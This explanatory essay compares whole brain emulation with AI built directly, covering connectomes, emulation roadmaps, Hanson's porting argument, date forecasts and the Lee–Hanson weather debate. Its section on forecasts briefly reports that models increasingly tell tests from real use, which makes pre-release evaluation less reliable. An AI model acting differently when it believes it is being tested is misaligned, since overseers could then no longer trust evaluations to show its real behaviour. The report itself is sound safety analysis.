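# Copying a brain or building AI from scratch: risk, predictability and the comparison with weather simulation

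## What the two routes are, and what it means to understand one

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of making software with human-level abilities by scanning a brain and running a detailed computer model of it. The main alternative is to build artificial intelligence (AI) directly, without copying a brain. Every AI product on the market was built directly, and nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Researchers who compare the two routes mostly want to know which is more likely to work and which would produce the safer machine. The answers depend a good deal on how they define "AI built directly", "understanding" a mind and "risk".

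### Copying a brain

A brain works largely through its neurons, cells that pass electrical signals. A neuron collects signals from other neurons along branching fibres, and when enough of them arrive close together, it fires a brief pulse down a separate fibre. The pulse reaches other neurons at junctions called synapses, where it usually releases a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, most with thousands of synapses each. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Researchers published the first in 1986, for a worm with 302 neurons. The largest to date, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026), covers the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly.

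An emulation is a computer model built from a scan of a particular brain and detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Some researchers reserve the word for models that reproduce a brain's inner workings, and call the rest simulations. The standard account of how to make one, Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), divides the work into scanning, translation and simulation.

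Present methods of scanning a brain require dead tissue. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, describes the process for a fly. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, set it in resin and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). An electron microscope photographs every slice. Software follows each fibre from one slice to the next, and people then correct its mistakes, such as two neurons fused into one or a branch that stops halfway. The finished map shows which neurons touch each other and how many times, but not how strong a signal passes at each contact or how the contact changes when the animal learns.

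Translation turns the pictures into a functional model, that is, equations for how each neuron and synapse responds to its inputs. A common simple choice treats the neuron as a leaky store of charge. Let V be the voltage across the cell's membrane, V₀ its resting value, I the incoming signal (in the same units) and τ a number that sets how fast the charge drains away. Then

τ · dV/dt = (V₀ − V) + I

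and whenever V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V drops back. The connectome settles which neurons contribute to I. It does not settle τ, the threshold or the strength of each synapse, so someone has to measure these, infer them from the pictures or guess. One fly model from 2024 gives every neuron in the brain the same threshold and the same τ, because nobody can measure them cell by cell.

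Partly for this reason, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, put recording the activity of neurons in the living animal ahead of the scan. Modellers can then tune the equations until the model reproduces the recordings, and test it on recordings they set aside. How much detail the equations need is an open question. Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven levels of detail, from whole functional modules down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most of the experts put the answer between level 4, networks of individually firing neurons, and level 6, which adds the concentrations of chemicals in each part of the cell.

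Brains also change as they work. Synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish with experience, over seconds to weeks. In addition to the equations above, researchers have to find the update rules, which govern how synapses and neurons change. A model without these rules is a frozen emulation. It could respond to a question but could not learn from it or remember it afterwards. *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Schons, the physician who led the 2025 report, counts such change among the components that any viable emulation must include.

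Running the model takes memory, processors and fast links between them. It also takes a body and an environment, to supply the signals that normally come from the eyes and skin and to respond to the signals sent to the muscles. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore include a simulated body and environment among the requirements, though a robot could replace the simulated body. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected a fly brain model to a virtual fly in a physics engine, as The Decoder reported in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

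The requirement that the copy be of a particular brain is demanding. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a "species generic" emulation, which has the full range of human behaviour and capacity to learn, from an individual one, whose activity would resemble the original brain's more than any other brain's. Schons expects the first human-scale models to be generic, since researchers will almost certainly have to pool data from many brains to fill the gaps. Such a model might well have human abilities without being a copy of any particular person's brain.

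### Building AI from scratch

AI built from scratch is AI that is not a copy of any brain, whether people write it by hand or train it on data. The phrase used to have a narrower meaning. In *The Singularity*, a philosopher's survey of the paths to human-level AI, Chalmers (2010) used "from scratch" for direct programming, in which people write the whole program, perhaps along with a database of facts about the world. He listed machine learning separately, as a starting system plus a learning algorithm that leads to AI in the right environment. He doubted that direct programming would be the path that succeeded. Still, people who contrasted AI with emulation in the debates of that time mostly meant programmed AI, which would be designed from principles that its designers first had to discover.

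Developers build today's leading AI systems by training them. They set up a large network of simple units, with an adjustable number, or weight, on each link between units. They feed it text, images and other data, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network's output fits the data better. They then refine the network for particular uses, a stage called post-training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes a growing share of recent improvement to this stage. No engineer writes the rules by which the system answers a question at any point in the process. An argument from 2010 about what the builders of AI must know may therefore be right about hand-written programs but wrong about trained ones.

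Artificial neural networks take their name and a little of their design from neurons, but they are not models of a brain. Schons compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping wings. Training a network on a person's own words would not make it a model of that person's brain either. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model trained on somebody's diary, which holds far less information than the brain that produced it. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if a user asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

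Brain-like AI, also called neuromorphic AI, lies between the two routes. Its builders study the brain and borrow some of its working principles, but copy no individual brain. Eth (2017) points out in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* that brain-like AI needs more conceptual understanding of how the brain works, while emulation needs more knowledge of its details. He places the simulation of a generic human brain somewhere between brain-like AI and emulation, so the borders are not sharp. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), a Stanford project aims to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists plan to collect over five years. This project is also hard to classify, because its model would be trained, as today's AI is, but would have to match a brain.

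### Method, parts and mind

People who make a mind by either route may understand the method, the component parts or the mind that results, and understanding one of these does not imply understanding the others. A monk, for example, can copy a book in a language he cannot read. He has to know the method, which includes ruling the page, keeping the lines in order and checking his sheet against the original. He also has to know the letters, at least well enough to distinguish them from each other and from stains. But he doesn't need to know what the book is about.

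A monk can copy a manuscript by reproducing the shapes of its letters. Copying a brain is harder in one respect, because the copied neurons also have to act. Whoever makes the copy must know how each part behaves as well as what it looks like.

A closer case is a computer chip, the processor of an early Atari games console. A team of enthusiasts stripped off its casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the wiring of all 3,510 transistors. The simulator they wrote from this tracing could run *Donkey Kong*. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, then examined the simulated chip with methods that neuroscientists use on brains. Among other tests, they disabled the transistors one at a time while the chip ran three different games. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, disabling any of another 1,560 stopped every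 game, and disabling some of the rest stopped only one. The transistors that stopped only *Donkey Kong* perform small general operations, such as parts of an addition, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they are specific to that game. Although the copy worked, none of the methods led to the account of the processor that electrical engineering students learn.

The chip, however, was easy to copy. It has one type of transistor, and engineers knew exactly how that transistor behaves before anyone photographed the chip. The brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and they behave partly at random. The case shows that people can make a working copy without understanding the whole if they already know the parts, but not whether anyone can come to know the parts of a brain that well. Sandberg and Bostrom call the assumption that they can "component tractability", and list it among those on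 which emulation depends. They add that in practice some understanding of function will be necessary, if only to recognise which data matter.

With trained AI, the gap in understanding is different. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that the code that defines and trains a network to recognise objects can take fewer than 100 lines, and that students learn to understand it. Anyone with the files can also read every weight and elementary operation. But in 2019 nobody could explain how such a network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that this knowledge cannot be compressed. Three rules are enough to avoid ever losing at noughts and crosses, but no one has found a short list of rules for playing Go well, and a network that recognises everyday things has to store many facts that don't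 follow from any principle. Researchers have since come to partly understand trained systems. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, now has techniques that put some of a model's internal activity into readable text.

People who design a mind by hand have to understand it, or at least a design for it, before they have it. People who train a network or emulate a brain could in principle end up with a mind they do not understand. But engineers know what a network's units do because they invented them, while neuroscientists have to find out what neurons do.

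### Two kinds of risk, two kinds of forecast

Project risk is the chance that a route fails or stalls, for example because the scans are too coarse, the money runs out, or a training method stops yielding improvements. Outcome risk is the chance that the product does harm once it exists.

By Eth's account, emulation does well on outcome risk but badly on project risk. He considers it safer than AI built from scratch because a copied human would keep compassion and other human values, to the extent that the original person held them, and because psychologists and psychiatrists already have ways of detecting antisocial tendencies in a human mind. But he also thinks emulation is unlikely without probes small enough to study what happens inside synapses, in a living brain and on a large scale, and these were still only a hope when he wrote. Both ratings can be disputed, but they need separate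 arguments, because evidence that a copied mind would be kind doesn't show that the scanning is feasible.

Forecasts divide in the same way, into those about the course of a project and those about the behaviour of the resulting system. A predictable outcome can also be a bad one, as when a plan is certain to fail. Schons forecasts that the first human emulation will cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s, though he adds that it could easily cost ten times more and arrive 20 to 50 years later. None of these figures helps predict how the emulation would behave. Conversely, someone could know a woman's habits and temper well enough to guess what a faithful copy of her would do, but have no idea whether anyone will ever make one.

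Bengio and colleagues report both kinds of uncertainty about trained AI. They consider it plausible that the project's progress between now and 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. They also find that the systems already in use succeed at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. Tests before release have become a less reliable guide to behaviour afterwards, they report, because models now more commonly distinguish a test from real use.

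## The case for copying a brain

Supporters of emulation call it the better understood route because they can already list its steps (scanning, translation and simulation), and laboratories do some of each on a small scale. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 that emulation has a well-defined goal, which extrapolations of current technology could apparently reach, whereas with AI nobody had "any clear metric of how far we are from success". They did not think emulation would be easy, but researchers can measure their progress when the goal is fixed and the steps are known.

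### Knowing the parts

The argument rests on Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis that an emulation team needs a database of the relevant low-level facts about the brain and the rules by which each part changes state from moment to moment. A computer could then work out the brain's next state from its present one, and repeat. The team needs to know how a piece of cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) is wired and how it responds to signals, but not why it is wired that way.

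For example, groups of neurons sometimes fire in a shared rhythm, which may help the brain combine separate features, such as an object's colour and shape, into one perception. A team copying a brain could reproduce the rhythm without having heard of this theory. If the rhythm arises from the properties of neurons and their connections, a correct model of those will produce it too. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that the team would have to know something about such higher-level activity to test its model.

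A team can make up for some of what it doesn't know about the brain by simulating it in finer detail. To model the brain as a network of firing neurons, the team has to know which features of a neuron matter and sum them up in a few equations. If it can't, it can divide each neuron into about ten thousand compartments and compute the electrical state of each one. If that isn't enough, it can add the concentrations of chemicals in every compartment. Each finer model requires less insight into what the parts are for, but more arithmetic. With 10¹⁵ compartments in the brain, 1,000 operations per compartment at each step and 10,000 steps a second, the electrical model needs 10²² operations a second. The chemical model needs about 10²⁵. On the more optimistic of two projections that Sandberg and Bostrom made in 2008, a million dollars would buy enough computing for the electrical model in 2033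 and for the chemical one in 2044. By these figures, a team that had to include the chemistry would wait eleven more years for its computers, but would not need a theory of how the brain thinks.

Computing can replace insight only up to a point. Finer models need finer data from the scan, and simulating every molecule would take 10⁴³ operations a second, which computers would not reach until 2111 even on the optimistic projection. Emulation also requires a level of detail below which nothing affects the brain's behaviour except through quantities that the model already includes. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Physicists can predict how the light in a laser builds up and dies away without following individual atoms, and people can emulate an old computer by modelling its bits, without its electric currents. Turbulent fluids have no such level. Sandberg and Bostrom accept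 that if brains had none either, nobody could emulate them.

They propose to find out by experiment, starting with small nervous systems. Their milestones run from a simple animal such as a worm, through an insect or snail that can learn, to a mouse, a larger mammal and a human. At several of these stages, a failure would be easy to see. For instance, researchers could train an insect before they scan it, then check whether the emulation responds as the animal had learned to. A team that could emulate a mouse but not a monkey would know roughly what remained, because the same methods would have to work on a larger brain.

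AI had no such series of milestones when people made this argument. Robin Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, recalled in AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that people in the 1960s expected a machine that had mastered chess to be capable of anything. Machines did master chess, but this turned out to be a poor guide to how much work was left.

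### Porting the brain's software

Hanson compares emulation to porting, which means moving a program from an old computer to a new one. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he explained to the science journalist Horgan that there are two ways to do this. One is to watch the old program, guess how it works and write a new one that works the same way. The other is to write an emulator, software that makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the old program on it unchanged. Writing an emulator requires understanding the old machine but not the program. In a brain, the cells correspond to the machine. Hanson says that emulating a brain requires cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and a model of how each type of cell processes signals. Modellers therefore have to model hundreds of cell types rather than work out tens of billions of cells individually.

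However, nobody has a manual for the neuron, as programmers usually do for a machine whose software they port. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson expected computers and scans to be good enough within a few decades, but thought the cell models might well take longer. Still, he argued that researchers had already made adequate models of some components with modest effort, and had no reason to expect the rest to be harder. This is the weakest step in his case, because researchers tend to begin with the cells that are easiest to reach and record from, so early successes may be poor evidence that the others can be modelled as easily. Hanson also needs the models to be simple enough to run. He defends this with his claim of decoupling, that an evolved signal processor keeps its signals largely independent of its other physical details.

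The other half of his argument concerns AI. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* records his discussion with staff of the grant-making organisation, who thought that a few more advances as significant as deep learning (the training of large neural networks) might be enough for human-level AI. Hanson disagreed. He thinks the brain consists of many modules with different structures, and that a single mental task may involve many of them. The more modules a system has, the less it gains from an improvement to one. Organisms, economies and large pieces of software mostly get better through small changes to many details, and he expected the same of intelligence. If he is right, people who build a mind by hand have to make an enormous number of separate innovations, whereas people who copy one get the results of evolution's innovations without having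 to list them.

In *AI Progress Estimate*, a 2012 blog post that he updated for several years, Hanson guessed that his own field of AI had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human ability in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. In *The Age of Em*, a talk on his book about a world of emulated workers, he compared this with roughly one century for emulation. AI has since advanced far faster than he projected.

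His method also gave very different answers depending on whom he asked. A specialist in robotic grasping told him that the field had moved less than 1 per cent of the way in twenty years, and a specialist in language processing said 20 per cent. An expert in constraint satisfaction, the study of problems such as timetabling, replied that machines had passed human ability twenty years earlier. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies the same method to a larger survey from 2016. The answers of all respondents together implied human-level AI in 36 years, while the answers of those with at least twenty years in their subfield implied 142 years. These results weaken Hanson's prediction that AI would come late, but they support Sandberg and Bostrom's complaint that nobody had a reliable way to measure how far away it was.

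### A model of the date

If we know the steps of emulation, we should be able to forecast when people will complete them. Sandberg (2014) attempted this in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* by drawing a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculating the result, and repeating the process for 100,000 scenarios to see how the results spread. Each scenario followed these steps.

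First he drew R, the level of detail an emulation would need, from a bell curve centred on detailed models of the cells' electrical behaviour. He based this choice on the poll of experts at the 2007 workshop. The level of detail determines the number of parts to simulate, and so the computing power required, C, in operations per second.

Next he drew a budget for computing, B, between a million and a billion dollars, in such a way that one to ten million was as likely as a hundred million to a billion. To project the price of computing he took historical data, drew a random sample from them and fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off as computers approach physical limits. Each new sample gave a slightly different curve. If M(t) is the computing power that a dollar buys in year t, the hardware is ready in the first year when

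M(t) · B ≥ C

For the scanning, he assumed that serious work would start in some year D, equally likely to be any of the next thirty. He drew the time from start to success from a bell curve with a mean of ten years and a standard deviation of ten, and turned any negative number positive. A standard deviation is a measure of spread, and about two thirds of the draws from a bell curve fall within one of them from the mean. The neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a working model also started in year D, but with a standard deviation of thirty years, because he found it the hardest part to estimate. Emulation then arrives when the slowest of the three is ready:

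arrival = max(hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date)

Of the scenarios in which emulation arrived, a quarter reached it by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. Only 2.4 per cent reached it before 2040. Hardware was the last to be ready in 56 per cent of scenarios, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. In a fifth of all the scenarios, computing power levelled off before it was sufficient for emulation.

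The dates depend heavily on the curve used to project computing. When Sandberg replaced the S-shaped curve with steady exponential growth, the middle date moved from 2064 to 2115. The exponential gives a later date, even though it never levels off, because it follows the long-run trend and misses a speed-up after 2000. With an older set of data and the original type of curve, the middle date was 2059, but computers never became good enough in 51 per cent of scenarios. Sandberg wrote that other data and curves do not change his conclusions drastically. That seems to understate their effect, since the change of curve moved the middle date by 51 years, while the middle half of his original dates spans only 27.

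Sandberg acknowledges a deeper problem with the estimate for neuroscience, which is that nobody can tell which past projects resemble translating a scan into a working model until the work is well under way, too late for the comparison to help. Engineers who want to scale up a scanner, by contrast, can look at how long similar projects took, and he compares that task to sequencing the human genome. His thirty years for neuroscience are therefore a guess at how much he doesn't know. He recommends taking the predictions with "a great deal of salt" and describes them as largely a combination of his guesses. The model is still useful because anyone who disagrees with a guess can change it and see how the date changes.

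### Latest of three, or sum of many

A simpler calculation shows why a project's structure affects how well people can forecast it. The numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates of when either technology will arrive.

Suppose emulation needs computers, scanners and cell models, and that forecasters can follow the trend in each. They are sure that each will be ready between 20 and 40 years from now, but have no idea when within that period, and the three dates are independent. The chance that all three are ready by year t is then

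((t − 20) / 20)³

The probability that emulation has arrived reaches one half after about 36 years. There is a one in ten chance that it comes before year 29, and the same chance that it comes after year 39. The range is narrow partly because teams can work on all three technologies at once, so their delays overlap. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly say that work on each of the real technologies can advance before the others are complete, although slow progress in one can reduce funding and demand for the rest.

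Now suppose that AI needs a series of insights, each of which has to come before the next. They arrive at random, one every ten years on average. Nobody knows how many it will take, but after each there is a one in five chance that it was the last. In any year, then, there is a one in ten chance of an insight and a one in five chance that it completes the work, which makes one in fifty. The chance that AI has arrived by year t is

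1 − e^(−t/50)

where e is about 2.718. The middle date is year 35, almost the same as for emulation, but the range from the earliest tenth to the latest tenth runs from year 5 to year 115. Waiting doesn't help the forecasters either. If AI hasn't arrived after 30 years, they should still expect to wait another 50 on average, whereas with emulation they would know that at most ten years remained.

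Hanson's view of AI complicates this comparison. In the AI Impacts interview he distinguishes progress that comes in one lump from progress that comes in many small steps. A single discovery with an average wait of two centuries would have a half per cent chance of arriving in any year, including the next. With many small steps, the quick and slow ones mostly cancel out, and he suggests that the total time might be within 10 per cent or so of the average. If AI takes exactly 100 small innovations in sequence, each with an average wait of six months, the average total is again 50 years, but the range shrinks to between 44 and 57. So if Hanson is right that AI needs a great many innovations, it should be slow but not hard to predict, unless nobody knows how many are needed. If any number from 50 to 200 is equally likely, the range widens to between 32 and 93 years.

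Emulation loses its advantage if one of its steps resembles the search for insights. Suppose the cell models depend on an unforeseen discovery, such as a way cells store memories that present scanners can't detect, and that each year there is a one in fifty chance of making this discovery. The computers and scanners still arrive between years 20 and 40. The middle date for emulation moves only from year 36 to year 39, but the late end of the range moves from year 39 to year 115, the same as for AI. Even if the chance that such a discovery is needed is only one in three, the late end moves to year 60.

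| Illustrative case | One in ten arrive before year | Half arrive before year | One in ten arrive after year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation, three known trends | 29 | 36 | 39 |
| Emulation, one in three chance of a hidden discovery | 30 | 37 | 60 |
| Emulation, hidden discovery certain | 32 | 39 | 115 |
| AI, unknown number of large insights | 5 | 35 | 115 |
| AI, exactly 100 small innovations | 44 | 50 | 57 |
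| AI, between 50 and 200 small innovations | 32 | 62 | 93 |

The argument that emulation is the more predictable project therefore depends on whether its steps are as well known as they look. Computing has decades of price data, and scanning is largely a matter of engineering. The functional model and the update rules for learning are most likely to require a discovery that nobody has foreseen. Sandberg refused to treat the functional model as an ordinary trend, which suggests that he saw this danger. Sandberg and Bostrom note that investors can pay for more scanners or computers relatively easily, but that funding does less to close gaps in the understanding of neurons.

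### Dates, warnings and behaviour

These arguments are more about when the project would succeed than whether it would, because Sandberg assumes that researchers can solve the problem of interpreting a scan. He says that nobody can estimate the probability that this assumption is false. The milestones do reduce one project risk, because a team that cannot emulate a worm or an insect will learn this long before it has paid to emulate a human brain.

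Even a good forecast of the date might not give people much warning that emulation was about to arrive. If computers are ready last, emulations of smaller animals should come first. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a mouse brain, which has about a thousandth as many synapses as a human brain, would become affordable 11 to 19 years before emulating a human one. If neuroscience comes last, however, the computers and scanners will already be available, and a team could go quickly from simple animals to people after years of no apparent progress. There might also be enough spare computing to run a great many emulations at once, or a few very fast. In Sandberg's model, a million dollars would never pay for more than one emulation on arrival when hardware was the bottleneck, but it would sometimes pay for billions when neuroscience or scanning came last.

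The argument also does not cover outcome risk. A team could finish on schedule and, as Sandberg and Bostrom allow, still not understand how the brain's components produce intelligence. It would then have no theory for predicting what the emulation would do.

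## The objection that a brain is like the weather

In January 2011 Hanson described his idea of porting the brain's software on EconTalk, an economics podcast. The technology writer Timothy B. Lee replied the same week, in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain* (2011), that there was no reason to think anyone would ever make a working software copy of a brain. Hanson answered on his blog, Lee wrote again, and Hanson added a short rejoinder. They disagreed about scale separation, Sandberg and Bostrom's term for the existence of a level of detail below which nothing affects the brain's behaviour. Lee doubted that anyone could find such a level in a brain, and Hanson argued that evolution must have produced one.

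### Why computers are easy to copy

Lee began by explaining why one computer can emulate another. The designers of an old games console, for example, wrote a specification of the details that matter, such as that a certain instruction adds two numbers. Someone writing an emulator implements the specification and ignores everything else. Because the specification is mathematically precise, a well-made emulator behaves exactly like the console for as long as it runs.

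The brain has no written specification, so modellers have to judge which physical details matter, and Lee argued that they will always leave out some that do. He therefore used "emulation" only for exact copies of designed machines and called any model of a natural system a "simulation", which is never more than approximately right. This makes whole brain emulation impossible by definition, but his argument doesn't depend on the definition. He expected small inaccuracies in the model of each neuron to grow into large errors across a whole brain, just as small errors in weather models ruin long-range forecasts. He added that decades of faster computers had improved those forecasts only modestly. He also doubted that anyone could reduce a neuron, itself a complex living system, to equations simple enough to compute.

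Emulators are less exact than this suggests, because they copy only what their authors chose to copy. One of Lee's commenters, TJ Parker, pointed out that an emulator of a 1980s arcade processor can run all its games without reproducing what happens when a diode fails or the machine overheats. Parker also denied that small errors always grow. Engineers simulate physical devices with numbers that the computer rounds at every step, and the results are usually good enough to use.

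People don't always need the designers' specification either, as the enthusiasts who copied the Atari processor showed. But it helped them that the designers had used transistors so that each is either on or off. Lee's objection is strongest here, because nobody designed neurons to be so easy to summarise.

### Signals and everything else

Hanson replied in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He accepted that no human had designed the brain, but said that natural selection had shaped it over millions of years to perform particular functions, mainly processing signals. A signal processor maintains an intended relation between its inputs and outputs. Every known signal processor is a physical object that can vary in vastly more ways than its signals do. A hearing aid, for example, can be warmer or cooler, and it shakes when its wearer walks. Its designers have to keep such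 changes from affecting the sound, because otherwise the device would not do its job.

This is what Hanson means by decoupling. Let s be the state of all the signals in the system, u the input from outside and r everything else about its physical condition. In general the next state of the signals could depend on all three:

s(next) = F(s, u, r)

In a decoupled system r makes almost no difference, so a modeller can leave it out:

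s(next) ≈ G(s, u)

To emulate a brain, a team would have to identify the signals in each part and learn how that part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Hanson expected these signals to be a tiny fraction of the brain's physical activity. He allowed for a rare exception in which a processor needs random numbers, which it can take from almost any physical source. By contrast, the weather has no function to perform, so nothing has shielded a storm's path from small disturbances in the air.

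His main evidence was the artificial ear, or cochlear implant, which about 200,000 people had by then. A microphone picks up sound, and a processor turns it into electrical pulses that stimulate the nerve leading from the ear to the brain. The device reproduces very little of the ear's physical detail but serves most of the same practical purposes, though Hanson conceded that someone with one natural and one artificial ear could probably tell them apart. It works partly because the listener's brain adapts, usually through months of practice at making sense of the new signals. If a team replaced every part of a brain at once, no healthy brain would remain to adapt to the model's faults.

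Hanson also observed that people think almost as well as usual after a knock on the head, or with odd chemicals in their brains. Even on moderate doses of drugs that interfere with neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons, they can do most of what most jobs require. The knock on the head is weak evidence because it disturbs the brain only briefly, and afterwards the neurons follow their usual rules. In a model with the wrong equations, they would follow the wrong rules all the time. Drugs are a closer test because they alter synapses' responses for hours. But anaesthetics also change how neurons respond, and they can stop thought altogether. Brains evidently tolerate only some errors in their parts, and a modeller would need to know which ones they tolerate.

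Finally, Hanson set a lower standard for success. His main claim was that emulations could replace human workers in most of the economy, and for that purpose the equivalent of people "on mild drugs" would be enough. A copy could therefore differ noticeably from the original and still count. But the scan would have to capture what a particular person had learned, as well as how human brains work in general, because a copied accountant has to remember accountancy.

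### Artificial ears and folded proteins

In his second post, *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, Lee complained that Hanson had changed his claim. On the podcast, Hanson had seemed to say that people could scan a brain and port it without understanding how it works. Now he wanted them to identify the brain's key signals and what each part does with them, which Lee thought required understanding the brain in some detail. Hanson answered in a note added to his own post that decent models of the cell types would be enough.

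The understanding Hanson asked for was knowledge of the parts, while Lee meant knowledge of the functions the parts perform together. Sandberg and Bostrom had conceded that these two kinds of understanding are hard to keep entirely separate. A commenter on Overcoming Bias later remarked that how much a modeller can leave out depends on how much the modeller understands.

Lee also rejected the example of the ear. Engineers had known how to turn sound into electrical signals for more than a century. They knew what an ear does and built a different device to do it, without scanning an ear. Lee is right about this. The implant was built from scratch, as AI is. It shows that a brain can use signals from a device with quite different physics, which supports decoupling, but it doesn't show that anyone can copy an organ without first knowing what the organ does.

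Lee admitted that readers had good reasons to dislike his weather example, so he offered another. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which folds into a shape that largely determines what it does in the cell. In 2011 biologists could read the sequence of a chain and knew the chemistry of its links fairly well, but they generally could not compute its shape. Computer scientists believed the general problem to be NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method is fast on every large case. Lee doubted that even the most powerful computers would predict the shape of an arbitrary sequence "within our lifetimes". He argued that, in the same way, a perfect scan and a perfect knowledge of neurons might not let anyone compute what 100 billion of them would do together, because natural selection does not select for ease of calculation.

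Hanson replied that protein folding, like the weather, did not evolve to process signals and so has no reason to show decoupling. Two of Lee's commenters found a more basic problem. Peter noted that NP-hardness concerns a problem's hardest cases, and that many NP-hard problems are easy in typical cases. Aram added that nature probably does not solve the hardest cases either, since a protein may settle into a stable shape that is not the most stable one. He estimated that the time to simulate a biological process step by step grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms, although the time per atom could still be prohibitive.

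Running an emulation is a calculation of this second kind. It works out each brain state from the one before, rather than searching all possible states for the best one. If a brain has twice as many neurons and synapses, each simulated second takes about twice as much computing. An emulation may still need more computing than anyone can provide, but NP-hardness is not the reason.

Lee's forecast proved wrong for most natural proteins within ten years. In 2020 DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold predicted the shapes of most of the proteins in a blind contest about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them. DeepMind later published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold is less reliable, however, for an arbitrary amino-acid sequence with no relatives in nature.

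AlphaFold only partly helps Lee's opponents, because it doesn't compute a protein's shape by simulating the protein's parts. Its developers trained it on well over 100,000 shapes that biologists had already measured, and it also compares the protein's sequence with those of related proteins in other species. To predict a brain's behaviour in the same way, a team would need a great many brain scans, each paired with a record of what that brain did afterwards, and nobody has such a collection. Even with that data, the team would produce a network trained to imitate brains, which is closer to today's AI than to a copy built up from known parts. Lee's example no longer works, but AlphaFold doesn't refute his more general point that knowing the parts and their rules may not be enough to compute the whole in practice. Learned predictors could still help with smaller steps in emulation, such as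 estimating a synapse's strength from its appearance, if researchers measured enough synapses to train them.

### Predicting a person and replacing one

Several of Lee's readers thought that he had confused two goals. A forecaster wants to know what the real atmosphere will do on Monday, whereas someone who emulates a brain usually wants a mind that works, and may not care whether it does what the original person would have done. A commenter called Pender wrote under Lee's first post that meteorologists would already have succeeded if a weather simulation only had to look plausible to an observer. Another commenter, Maxwell, suggested that a weather model could pass a kind of Turing test, in which judges try to tell its output from historical records.

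Joshua Grass, a commenter on Lee's second post, used a thought experiment to distinguish predicting a brain from simulating one. Suppose someone puts a brain in a jar, runs a scan of it on a computer and gives both the same inputs for a year. The computer has predicted the brain if both end the year in the same state, but has only simulated it if they end in different states and both still function well. Grass thought prediction was impossible because the brain has randomness that nobody can know in advance. Matt, another commenter, said the biological person would probably not behave identically either if anyone could run the same year twice.

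A copy can therefore be good without matching its original from moment to moment. A man might order tea on 70 per cent of mornings and coffee on the rest, with no detectable pattern. An emulation that also orders tea on 70 per cent of mornings has reproduced his habit, even if it does so on different days. An emulation that orders tea on 20 per cent of mornings has the habit wrong, although it is no more erratic than he is. The corresponding distinction in weather is between a day's rain and the climate. Ken C., commenting on Lee's first post, noted that a butterfly might change the track of a storm but would not change the climate.

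This answers Lee's objection only for random variation. It does not help if the errors change the habits themselves or prevent the model from thinking at all. The activity in a badly balanced model might die out or spread into something like a seizure, making the model useless. How close a copy must be also depends on its purpose. Hanson's workers need their skills, but someone who hoped to live on as an emulation would presumably want to keep their memories and character too.

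In the comments, Lee said he had focused on prediction because Hanson had done so in the interview. He did not deny that people might one day build machines with human-like intelligence, but he expected them to do it by learning how the brain works at a high level and then writing new software, rather than by porting a brain.

### Does evolution produce decoupling?

In 2012 the economist Bryan Caplan accused Hanson of arguing from the metaphor that the mind is a computer, and so concluding that people can copy a mind as they copy a computer's data. Hanson replied, as quoted in Econlib (2012), that a mind is literally a signal processing system. The weather also turns inputs into outputs, such as sunlight into wind and rain, so Hanson's argument needs the stronger claim that selection favoured brains in which the signals were independent of other physical details. A commenter on Overcoming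 Bias agreed that selection would push in this direction, but doubted that it would make the signals fully independent. The commenter's reasons were that the brain has other functions and has to fit inside a skull, and that evolution can only modify what already exists.

The physicist Richard Jones drew the opposite conclusion from the brain's origin in *Could We Upload A Brain To A Computer* (2016). Because nobody designed the brain, he saw no reason to expect a simple correspondence between its physical state and any digital logic. Engineers, by contrast, design transistors so that a circuit's state corresponds unambiguously to ones and zeros. The signals at a synapse also depend on molecules, which are far too numerous to simulate one by one. Hanson responded in *Reply to Jones on Ems* that the products of evolution do follow familiar design principles, such as separate organs and specialised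 cells. He added that people understand how bones and lungs work without modelling every molecule in them.

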